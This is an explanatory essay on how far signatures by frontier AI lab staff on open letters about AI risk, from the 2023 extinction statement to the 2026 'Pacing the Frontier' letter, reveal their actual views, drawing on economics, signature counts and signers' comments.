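# Open letters signed by staff of frontier AI labs as evidence of their views on AI risk

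## What a signature on an open letter can show

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Since 2023, some of their employees have signed open letters about severe risks from AI. One such risk is misuse, such as using a model to design a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Another is loss of control, in which a system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Some signers think this could end in human extinction. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Dan Hendrycks, the non-profit's director, listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks and a threat to human existence as a future one.

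There are four main letters. The first is the statement on extinction risk that the Los Angeles Times (2023) covered on 30 May 2023. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) followed on 4 June 2024, and a letter from lab employees supporting California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. *Pacing the Frontier*, of 28 July 2026, asks the US government to help build the means to slow AI development. Fortune (2026) opened its report on *Pacing the Frontier* with the number of signers, more than 1,200. Inferring the views of people who work at the labs from the views of the signers requires several facts besides that number.

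### Revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to learn what people want without asking them. If a shopper can afford either of two baskets of goods, x and y, and takes x, her choice shows that she prefers x to y. If she is consistent, she will not take y on another day when she can still afford x. Economists call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference, and one that a person reports, for example in a survey, a stated preference. Samuelson's method is appealing because a purchase, unlike a survey answer, costs the person money. However, the observer has to know what else the shopper could have bought and at what price, because someone who passes up a $5,000 bottle of wine may still like wine.

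Signing an open letter falls somewhere between answering a survey and making a personal sacrifice. Employees risk nothing by answering an anonymous survey, they can choose "somewhat agree", and the researchers know the size of the sample. If an employee resigns and gives up shares because she thinks her company is reckless, few people will doubt that she believes it. But hardly anyone can afford to do that, so outsiders learn little from resignations about the people who stay. Signing a letter takes only a minute, but it attaches the signer's name to someone else's words in front of her employer and colleagues. The consequences for her depend on the letter.

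Some letters have been much riskier to sign than others. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the signers wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and to stop punishing critics by hindering any "vested economic benefit", which at a start-up usually means shares the employee has already earned. Two years later, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told reporters that his company had helped shape the language of the 2026 statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so an OpenAI employee who signed it was publicly agreeing with management.

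When signing is risky, a signature is stronger evidence of the signer's own views, but the total number of signatures is weaker evidence of what everyone else thinks. If signing could end a career, the people who sign almost certainly mean it, and a great many who agree with them will not sign. If signing carries no risk, more of those people will sign, along with others who have no strong view and see no reason to refuse. Where the boss has signed, it may even be slightly risky not to sign.

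### Four things a reader needs

To infer staff's views from the number of signatures, a reader needs to know what the letter says, who could sign it, roughly whom the organisers asked, and what signers risked.

The text of a letter matters because signers endorse all of it at once. Suppose 80% of a company's staff accept each of three clauses, and their views on the clauses are independent. Then about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) accept all three. Real people's views on related clauses are correlated, so the loss is usually smaller, but the number who accept the whole letter can never exceed the number who accept its least popular clause. Organisers who want many signatures have a reason to write a weaker text, one that requires signers to believe less, and each signature then shows less about the signer's views.

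The signature rate is the number of signers divided by the eligible pool, which is everyone who could have signed. Fifty signatures are 5% of a company of 1,000 people but 25% of a research department of 200. Some letters are open to former employees, whose number outsiders rarely know. Others are open to all current staff, whatever their job. The list of signers that akrolsmir (2026) copied to GitHub in *Pacing the Frontier* includes a recruiter and an account executive as well as chief scientists, so dividing its length by the number of AI researchers at the labs would give too high a rate. An old headcount can also make the rate too high. If a company has doubled its staff since the last published figure, a rate based on that figure is twice what it should be.

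Who signs a letter depends partly on whom the organisers asked, since lists seldom grow by open invitation alone. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the March 2023 letter for a six-month pause in training the largest models, approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry in person weeks before publishing it. Inside a company, a letter may pass from friend to friend and reach the whole safety team before anyone in sales has heard of it. A count of signatures doesn't distinguish people who never saw the letter from those who read it and disagreed with it.

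### Why people sign, and why they do not

The best direct evidence on signers' reasons concerns the pause letter, and it is limited. It comes from a course paper by two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, that was not peer reviewed. They emailed 143 early signers, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Most of the people they quote are academics, and it is not known how the other 106 signers would have answered.

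Even so, the answers give reason to doubt that a signature means assent to a letter's text. Almost none of the contributors had much hope that the pause would happen. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signer had not read all of it. Benjamin Rosman, who works on robotics at the University of the Witwatersrand, thought that people ordinarily weigh up a letter and sign if its general sentiment is close enough to what they believe. Several contributors hoped to alert regulators or the public, and Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia thought that the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious.

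These signatories all told Struckman and Kupiec that AI development was going too fast, but no large majority of them expected the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe. Their signatures are therefore decent evidence that they objected to the pace of development, but poor evidence that they believed AI might destroy humanity.

Lab employees have further reasons to sign that professors mostly lack. They may sign out of loyalty to a manager or team, or because all their close colleagues have signed and their own absence would be noticeable. Others sign to show worried colleagues that they are not alone. Fortune reported that the signatories of the 2026 letter included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. Some junior staff probably signed because of names like these, but how many is unknown.

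Some people who agree with a letter also don't sign it, because they fear for their jobs or shares, hear of it too late, or object to one clause. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, signed the 2026 statement although he thinks an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good if people handle it carelessly. In his comment, included in the copy by akrolsmir, he explains that he would rather see careful planning than a sudden reaction to a crisis. A colleague with the same opinions could have refused to sign without being inconsistent. Signers and non-signers who came close to making the opposite choice may therefore hardly differ in what they believe.

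### Private opinion and common knowledge

In *Private Truths, Public Lies*, as quoted by the economics website Econlib, the economist Timur Kuran defines a person's private preference as what he would express without social pressure, and his public preference as what he conveys to others. Someone who chooses a public preference that differs from his private one is engaging in preference falsification. Kuran distinguishes this from self-censorship, which is only holding back. An engineer who worries about extinction but does not sign is censoring herself. If she also tells her team that the worry is silly, she is falsifying her preference. So is a colleague who thinks the worry is silly but signs because the team did. The number of signatures understates concern in the first two cases and overstates it in the third.

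Kuran was mainly interested in what happens when many people hide their views at once. In *Now out of Never* (2011), first printed in 1991, he argued that before the revolutions of 1989, East Europeans who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. In his account, each person has a threshold, a level of visible support at which speaking up becomes worth the risk. While few people speak, most people's thresholds are not met and the government looks secure. A minor shock can then lead a few more people to speak, which meets other people's thresholds, and open opposition grows quickly.

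An employee's decision to sign an open letter can depend on how many others have already signed. The sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out the effect of such thresholds for a crowd on the edge of a riot, and the same reasoning applies to a letter. Among 100 worried employees, the first might sign whatever the others do, the second once one name is up, the third once two are up, and so on. Each signature then prompts the next, and all 100 sign. If the second employee is slightly more cautious and also waits for two names, the list stops at one, though all 100 are equally worried in both cases. The number of signatures may therefore jump from one letter to the next without anyone changing their mind, and a short list may leave out many people who are waiting for others to sign. Organisers can avoid this by collecting names privately and publishing them together, so that nobody has to go first.

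A public list also changes what the staff know about each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) calls a fact mutual knowledge in a group if every member knows it. The fact is common knowledge if, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows that, and so on without end. In the encyclopedia's example, each student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows. When one student mentions it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student can now count on the others to know, and to know that she knows.

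Organisers of these letters have sought this effect deliberately. The Center for AI Safety wrote on the web page for its *Statement on AI Risk* that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it meant the statement "to create common knowledge" of how many experts take such risks seriously. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave the same reason in 2026, in the comments that akrolsmir copied. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, hoped that people in China, in the United States and at the various labs could coordinate once they saw that the others also want to slow down. Someone who signs for this reason cares about the number of signatures, and will accept wording that she would have cut from her own letter.

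### From a count to a share of the staff

A short formula ties these considerations together. Let s be the signature rate and let c be the share of staff who are concerned, in whatever sense the reader has settled on. Of the concerned, a share a sign. Of everyone else, a share b sign. The signers are then the concerned people who signed plus the others who signed:

s = c·a + (1 − c)·b

Epidemiologists use the same equation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. There a is the share of sick people whom the test catches and b is the share of healthy people for whom it gives a false alarm. Provided that a and b differ, the formula can be solved for the quantity of interest:

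c = (s − b) / (a − b)

If 50 of a lab's 1,000 staff sign a letter, s = 0.05. Three different guesses about a and b then lead to three different conclusions about the company.

| a (share of the concerned who sign) | b (share of the others who sign) | Concerned staff | Concerned staff among the 950 who did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 (10%) | 50 |
| 0.0625 | 0 | 800 (80%) | 750 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 (0%) | 0 |

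At the first company, half of the concerned people sign and nobody else does, so the 50 signatures come from a group of 100 concerned people. At the second, only one concerned person in sixteen signs, so the same number of signatures comes from a group of 800. Fear could explain that low rate, but so could limited reach, since 50 people would also sign if the letter reached only 100 of the 800 and half of those signed. At the third company, nobody is concerned, but one person in twenty signs to please a friend or because the text seems harmless. This 5% rate is enough to produce all 50 signatures because it applies to everyone who is not concerned, which at this company is all 1,000 people.

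The third case is unlikely with real letters. For c to be zero, every signer would have to be unconcerned, and signers' public explanations generally make that hard to believe. Even the reluctant signers whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed shared a worry. In practice, a count proves that some of the staff agree, but a reader can work out how many only if she knows a and b. If she is confident that b is close to zero, she can treat the signature rate as a minimum, so that at least 5% of the staff are concerned and the true share could be anything up to 100%.

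The shares of concerned and unconcerned staff who sign a letter have to be estimated from sources other than the list of signatures, such as an anonymous survey of the same staff or interviews with people who declined to sign. Small errors in these estimates matter most when few concerned staff sign. If 5% of all staff signed and none of them were unconcerned, raising the assumed signing rate among concerned staff from 6.25% to 12.5% cuts the estimated share of staff who are concerned from 80% to 40%.

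Comparisons between groups have the same problem, because one group can produce more signatures than another without having more concerned members. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 staff at the first lab sign, and 200 of the 1,000 staff at a second lab, where the chief executive's name heads the list. If only concerned staff sign, and 10% of them do so at the first lab and 40% at the second, then half the staff are concerned at both labs.

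## The 2023 statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 people had signed by then, according to the New York Times report *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. A letter two months earlier, which called for a pause in AI training, had few signatures from the leading labs and none from their executives.

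Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private. He also thought that people in AI wrongly believed that only a handful of their colleagues shared these concerns. If he was right, they had misjudged each other much as Kuran's East Europeans had. But Hendrycks had an interest in saying so, and he gave Roose no figures.

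The Center for AI Safety's web form did not allow anonymous signatures. It required a full name, title, affiliation and work email address, and the Center sent a message to that address for the signer to confirm. The organisers verified some people by personal contact instead. These checks make it likely that the people listed did sign and that they worked where they said they did. However, a lab employee who used the form would usually get the confirmation at an address her employer controlled. This could deter someone whose managers didn't take extinction risk seriously, though it would hardly matter to someone whose chief executive had signed.

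### What a signer had to believe

The organisers kept the statement short so that experts who shared a general concern could sign it even if they disagreed about which risks are worst or what to do. David Krueger, then a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a longer letter. Hendrycks told Roose that he did not want to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which would have diluted the message.

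Signers had to accept that AI poses some risk of human extinction and that reducing it deserves attention comparable to what the world gives pandemics and nuclear war, but not any particular estimate of the risk. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who signed, had recently put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 2%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also signed, and he thinks AI will very probably kill everyone if companies go on as they are.

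The statement gives no date for the danger, so a researcher could sign it whether they expected dangerous systems within five years or in fifty. It also proposes no law, treaty or pause, and leaves open whether companies or governments should reduce the risk. An employee could therefore sign it and go on training larger models without contradicting it.

Sam Altman signed the 2023 statement after refusing to sign the pause letter, which he had criticised for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) reported this criticism and pointed out that a 22-word statement hardly contains more nuance. But the pause letter asked OpenAI to stop training its largest models for six months, while the statement asked nothing of the company. Altman's choices show that he did not want that pause, but they do not show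 how worried he was, because a very worried chief executive and a mildly worried one could both have made them.

At least one person signed without believing even the text's minimal claim. Two days after the launch, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he does not think AI poses a risk of human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI is a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously but no cause for panic, and the headlines about extinction surprised him. Schneier concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements. His name was still on the Center for AI Safety's list in October 2024.

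Schneier's reading is hard to reconcile with the words "risk of extinction", and nobody knows how many signers shared it. Still, he reads carefully for a living, and the statement is only 22 words long. Moshe Vardi and Benjamin Rosman, two of the pause letter's signers whom the MIT students quoted, also signed this statement, which is a single sentence and had less in it for them to disagree with than the letter did.

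### The lab staff on the list

The Center invited AI scientists and "notable figures" to sign, according to TheWrap's *AI Leaders Warn*, so the signatories included the musician Grimes as well as Google DeepMind staff. Roose reported that the statement first went to a few high-profile experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about AI. It then reached several of the major labs, where some employees signed. The employees who heard of it before the launch were therefore mostly people connected to those experts or to someone who had already signed.

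The table counts the staff of four labs among the about 690 names displayed on the Center for AI Safety's page in October 2024. The page had a button to show more names, so the totals are minimums. Lab staff are signers who listed a post at a lab, including five who also listed a university post: Samuel Bowman and Roger Grosse at Anthropic, and David Silver, Elad Hazan and Karl Tuyls at Google DeepMind. The count excludes Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI at the time but listed only his chair at the University of Texas, and Adam D'Angelo, who was on OpenAI's board but ran a different company. The ranks follow the signers' own titles, and "executives" covers co-founders, chief officers, presidents and vice-presidents. The last column comes from an unofficial copy of the page as it stood on 31 May 2023, with about 376 names.

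| Lab | Executives | Directors, heads and team leads | Other staff | Total, October 2024 | Total, 31 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 4 | 19 | 29 | 15 |
| Anthropic | 6 | 4 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 11 | 49 | 64 | 33 |
| Meta | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| All four | 16 | 20 | 74 | 110 | 58 |

Two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also signed, as did 22 people who gave a post at Google outside DeepMind.

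The 110 lab staff in the table make up about 16% of the 690 signers, while about 370 signers, or just over half, have the word "professor" in their title. Five people with joint posts are in both groups. Many of the professors work on subjects other than AI, including physics, philosophy, law and art, so their number is weak evidence of opinion among academics who study AI.

Two thirds of the lab staff who signed the statement did not have an executive or team lead title. The best-known signatories are listed first, so someone who read only the top of the list would think the statement was a project of executives. Among the first 190 names, 9 of the 13 people from OpenAI and Anthropic are executives, compared with 12 of 44 among the 690 names.

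Junior staff mostly signed later. The combined number of signers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind rose from 58 on the day after the launch to 108, and 41 of the 50 later signers held neither an executive's nor a lead's title. This would be expected if cautious employees waited until their chief executive's name was public, or if most employees first heard of the statement from the news. The list does not show which explanation is correct.

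Concern about extinction clearly extended beyond the labs' safety staff. Among the signers, Nicholas Joseph led the team that does the main training of Anthropic's models, and Shyamal Anadkat belonged to OpenAI's "go to market" staff, who bring its products to customers. The share of signers who worked on safety is unknown, because most of the junior signers at OpenAI gave only the title "member of technical staff", which covers nearly any research or engineering job.

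Staff at these three labs risked almost nothing by signing. By the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, chief technology officer and chief scientist had all signed, as had Anthropic's chief executive, president and four other co-founders. Signatures from junior staff are therefore fairly weak evidence of their views, although the small number of signers suggests there was little pressure to join in. OpenAI had 29 signers, and could have produced many more if staff had signed out of loyalty alone.

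### Why the signature rate is not a measure of opinion

Few public headcounts exist for the labs in mid-2023, so signature rates have to be calculated from assumed ones. If OpenAI had 400 employees in May 2023, the 15 on the list the day after the launch were about 4% of its staff, and the 29 on the later list about 7%. If it had 700, the rates fall to 2% and 4%. For Anthropic, an assumed 150 employees gives 7% and then 10%. For Google DeepMind, an assumed 2,000 gives just under 2% and then 3%. The later rates are also based on May headcounts but may include signatories who joined the lab after May.

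Even with better headcounts, these rates would not measure what the staff thought, because not all staff were eligible to sign. The Center asked for AI scientists and notable figures, so a lawyer or recruiter at OpenAI did not qualify unless she was well known. The Center also checked submissions before adding names, so someone who filled in the form without fitting either category may not appear. Dividing by everyone on the payroll therefore makes the rate too low, and dividing by the research staff alone would require a figure that is even harder to find.

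The larger difficulty is that some of those who did not sign had probably not seen the statement before newspapers printed it. By then, their signatures would have added very little to a list that already included Hinton and their own chief executive. In the formula for the share of concerned staff, suppose that OpenAI had 400 employees and that only concerned employees signed. With 29 signatures, about 15% of the staff were concerned if half of the concerned employees signed, and about 73% if only a tenth did. Fear is an unlikely reason for a low signing rate at a lab whose leaders had signed. Indifference to open letters and not being asked are both likely reasons, and neither has much to do with beliefs about extinction.

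The list of signatories supports the claim that by May 2023 the chief executives of three leading labs, several of their co-founders and dozens of their researchers were willing to say publicly that AI might cause human extinction. Before then, an outsider could reasonably have thought that most people with this fear did not build AI systems.

### Did executives sign for the company's sake?

Many critics thought that the executives had signed because it was good for business. One version of this objection is that warning about extinction is good publicity, because it implies that the product is extraordinarily capable, and customers and investors pay for capability. The Los Angeles Times recalled a March 2023 column in which its technology columnist Brian Merchant argued that, for someone in Altman's position, apocalyptic talk about the power of AI "serves your marketing strategy".

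The other version concerns regulation. Alex Kantrowitz, a technology writer, noted that the Center's funding was opaque and speculated that the media campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for more regulation. Facebook and other social media companies had earlier asked for rules and were then included when lawmakers wrote them. Altman had supported requiring makers of large models to hold a government licence. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in ‘risk of extinction’* reported that opponents feared such licences could give a few companies a near monopoly, since established labs can afford to comply more easily than newcomers. TIME added that Altman had called for global regulation while objecting to the European Union's proposals. A company that wanted only rules that suited it would act this way, but so would someone who feared extinction and thought the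 European rules were badly designed.

A third criticism is that the executives' conduct did not match their words. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued that if the signers thought existing AI systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to national governments. According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta, later called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning of the dangers in public while building such systems himself.

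This argument works only against a signer who thinks the danger is close and that stopping alone would help. Signing the statement does not commit anyone to either view. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner whom IT Brew quoted, thought the companies kept working because of competitive pressure. A lab leader who believes a more careless rival would take his place can fear the technology and build it anyway. But an executive who cared only about profit would give the same explanation, so it is little evidence that a given executive is sincere.

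Litan also gave a reason to doubt the publicity theory. She called the statement "without precedent" and asked when technology entrepreneurs had ever told the public that their own product could wipe out the human race. Companies that want to seem impressive have safer ways to do it. Such a warning can frighten customers and invite more regulation than the company would like, and a lawyer could quote it back to the executive after an accident. These risks are real but distant, while the publicity came the same day, so her point weakens the publicity theory but doesn't rule it out.

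Some critics also thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI companies were already causing, which would give companies another reason to like it. According to TIME, Hendrycks replied on Twitter that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks are important too, and that societies can manage several risks at once. That is a fair defence of the statement, but it does not address the motives of the executives who signed it.

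A person can be both self-interested and sincerely afraid. But many executives would have had a reason to sign whether or not they were afraid, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they believe. What they said in private, or before they had a company to promote, is better evidence. The objection is much weaker for the other signatories. An engineer with shares in OpenAI gains if the company does well, but one more engineer's name on a long list brings it no publicity. Most of the professors had no lab to promote, and Hinton had just resigned from one.

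### Those who did not sign

LeCun was the best-known person who did not sign. He had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, and both of them signed. His missing signature is good evidence of his views because he had already dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The same is true of Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and teacher of machine learning, who wrote in *Existential Risk?* that scientists he really respected had signed the statement and that he still did not get it. Nearly all of the evidence about both men's views comes from these comments. Without them, their absence would look the same as that of Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry who had just asked the US Senate for more regulation. The Decoder listed Marcus as missing at the launch.

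Some companies also had no signers. CIO Dive found none from Amazon or Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. The Center noted in its press release that Meta's leaders had not signed, and TIME noticed that no Meta employees had either. Two Meta employees, a research scientist and a director of marketing science, had signed by October 2024.

The statement had 2 signers at Meta and 64 at Google DeepMind, but two differences between the companies would have lowered Meta's count even if its staff were just as worried. A scientist at Google DeepMind who signed was agreeing with Hassabis, while a scientist at Meta who signed was publicly contradicting LeCun, the company's most senior AI researcher. The statement had also spread through acquaintances of people who were already worried, and Meta probably had fewer such people to pass it on. Meta's staff may still have been far less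 worried, since people choose employers partly by outlook, and a researcher who feared extinction might well have avoided working under LeCun.

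## Calls to stop: the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute has published two texts that, unlike the extinction statement, committed their signers to a course of action. The 2023 letter called for a temporary halt to the largest training runs, and the 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence. Both collected tens of thousands of signatures, but hardly any are known to have come from lab staff.

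The first was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. It called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm and public funding for safety research, so someone could support the pause but object to another of its demands.

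Lab staff who signed the 2023 pause letter also had to endorse an unflattering account of their own work. The letter described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, and said that "unelected tech leaders", who for an OpenAI researcher included Sam Altman, must not make the decisions about such systems.

The second text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, was launched on 22 October 2025. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that the work would be safe and the result controllable, and the public strongly supported going ahead. Signers had to accept both conditions, so someone who thought scientists' agreement should be enough would have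 had a reason not to sign.

The two texts are hard to rank by strength. The 2023 pause was short but would have begun at once, with OpenAI's next model. The 2025 prohibition has no end date but covers only systems that don't exist yet, so an employee who thought superintelligence was decades away could sign and keep training models. The Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" and merely required adequate safety measures. Some lab staff probably took the word "prohibition" more literally. As Fortune (2025) pointed out at the launch, Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were actively pursuing superintelligence, so employees who signed would be opposing their own company's goal.

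### Real and false signatures

The Institute lists 31,810 signatures on the pause letter. Struckman and Kupiec reported over 50,000 in spring 2023, perhaps because they included names not yet checked.

Some of the early names were false. The Future of Life Institute had meant to keep the letter under embargo, but people shared it on social media too soon, and others then added names without permission, in some cases maliciously. Yann LeCun of Meta, for example, was listed but had not signed. The Institute admitted the problem in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, and promised that all the names at the top of the list were now genuine, but it gave no such assurance about the names further down.

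A few dozen false names hardly affect a total of 30,000, but they could easily distort a count of lab staff, which may be below ten. The Future of Life Institute now has stricter rules. It confirms an email address for every published signature, filters out spam and duplicates, and has someone review the names. It calls a signature "verified" only if it has also been in direct contact with the signer or can link to a public declaration of support.

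One copy of the 2025 statement's website shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition on the campaign site Ekō. The total had passed 120,000 by early December 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, and later reached 134,015. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, a forum post from the launch day, plex (2025) guessed that Ekō checked signers less and protected their privacy more. If so, a lab employee who wanted to support the ban discreetly could have signed there, and a count of lab staff on the main list would have missed them.

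### The signers from the labs

When the pause letter had 1,125 signatures, The Decoder found three DeepMind researchers and one Google developer among the signatories, and nobody from OpenAI. Others may have signed later. The Institute made a better count for the 2025 statement in November 2025, when it graded AI companies on safety. The table combines both counts.

| Company | Pause letter, first 1,125 signatures | Superintelligence statement, November 2025 |
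|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 |
| Anthropic | not reported | 6 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 5 |
| Meta | not reported | 0 |
| xAI | not yet launched | 0 |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | not reported | 0 |
| Z.ai | not reported | its chief executive |
| All signers | 1,125 | about 120,000 |

Fifteen people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2025 superintelligence statement, none of them in corporate leadership, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). They made up about one in 8,000 signers. The extinction statement had 108 signers from the same three labs, which were much smaller when most of those people signed. On the first day of the milder 2026 letter, akrolsmir recorded 533 signers from Anthropic alone.

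The only executive in the table is Peng Zhang, who runs Z.ai, a Chinese developer. His signature is consistent with staying in business, because a prohibition would bind his competitors too. It was similarly easy for Emad Mostaque, a co-founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, to sign the pause letter in 2023, since the Institute thought that very few developers could train anything larger than GPT-4.

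The share of each lab's staff who signed the 2025 statement again depends on assumed headcounts. If Anthropic had 2,000 employees in November 2025, OpenAI 4,000 and Google DeepMind 6,000, the shares were 0.3%, 0.1% and just under 0.1% respectively.

These low rates do not show that few staff agreed with the statement. In the Institute's own poll, published with the statement, 64% of Americans, or around 170 million adults, thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Even if all 134,015 signatures had come from the United States, fewer than one in 1,000 of the people who agreed would have signed. On the assumed headcounts, all three labs had a higher signature rate than the American public. But lab employees were far more likely to have heard of the statement, so the higher rate does not show that they were keener on a ban than other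 people.

### What the pause letter's signers wanted

Many of the early signers of the pause letter whom Struckman and Kupiec contacted did not agree with it, so the lack of signatures from lab employees does not necessarily show that few of them both supported a pause and dared to ask for one.

The two students wrote to the first hundred signers with public email addresses and to nearly every early signer connected with MIT, hoping the latter would notice a message from an MIT address. They offered a half-hour interview or a short form. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, law professors and chief executives. The one closest to a frontier lab was probably Phillip Isola, an MIT computer scientist who had spent a year at OpenAI as a visiting researcher. He blamed the speed of development on competition and did not think the developers were only after money.

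Some signers did want the pause. Peter Reiner thought it would be "a particularly wise decision", and Simon Mendelsohn, a software developer at the Broad Institute, thought it would give humanity more time to prepare. James Koppel, who has researched programming tools, wanted more than the letter asked for. He did not think anyone could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4, and he was willing to give up powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

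Struckman and Kupiec do not say how many signers wanted a pause, but more than a few thought a pause was unrealistic or the wrong step. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not expect a pause and does not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it is doing. He signed because he thought nothing else would have drawn so much attention from the press and regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, also had regulators in mind and thought a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop the companies either.

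These people signed mainly to get a worry into the news. The Institute wrote in its FAQs that signers who disagreed with parts of the letter were "OK". Elon Musk's signature is even harder to read as support for a halt, because he announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

A professor or retired executive who half agreed with the letter could sign it because it didn't criticise their employer. A DeepMind researcher who half agreed had the same reason to sign as Perilli but much more to lose. The lab employees who signed therefore probably agreed with the letter more than the typical professor on the list did, and many of those who didn't sign may have shared the professors' views.

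### Disagreement or fear

Beliefs about extinction cannot by themselves explain why so few lab staff signed the pause letter. At least 33 people at Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement by the end of May 2023, ten weeks after the date on the pause letter, and probably few of them had become afraid in between. The extinction statement asked for less, reached lab staff before its launch and had Demis Hassabis's signature. Any of these differences could have increased the number of lab staff who signed.

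The simplest explanation is that most lab staff do not want a halt. A few have said so online. One OpenAI employee said that dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but thought the odds of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades were tiny. The employee was happy to speed up development at OpenAI and would not support a ban or a pause. Someone with these views could honestly have signed the extinction statement, but not either of the Institute's texts.

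An employee who takes the danger seriously may still oppose a halt because they expect that only the careful labs would stop and the others would take the lead. The pause letter tried to address this by requiring all the key developers to take part, but Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed it, told the MIT students that a pause was unlikely, partly because companies do not trust each other to stop. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that enforcing the 2025 statement would require a global body with nearly unchecked power, and that nobody would enjoy signing a version that said so explicitly. People who think nobody should build these systems also rarely apply for jobs building them, so support for a halt is likely to be lower inside the labs than outside, even if no employee is afraid to speak.

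The other explanation is that staff were afraid to sign, because signing either text meant telling their managers in public that the company's main project should stop or should never be finished. However, some lab staff do make alarming statements under their own names. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, and two colleagues publicly backed some of his claims (Fortune, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another team at the company, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

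These posts make it doubtful that fear keeps senior staff at Anthropic from talking about extinction. They are weaker evidence that staff feel free to call for a ban. Anthropic's chief executive had signed a statement on extinction risk three years earlier, so Hubinger and Marks did not contradict company policy by calling AI dangerous, but asking the government to outlaw the company's goal would contradict it. Both men also lead teams, and junior engineers may feel less free to admit their worries, which may partly explain Marks's remark about seniority.

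Disagreement probably explains more of the missing signatures than fear does, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some employees who have publicly discussed a halt take the danger seriously but still oppose one, and the 15 who signed in 2025 show that signing was possible. But this evidence comes only from people willing to speak, and anyone too frightened to sign a letter is also unlikely to explain why in public. The public record therefore makes fear look rarer than it is.

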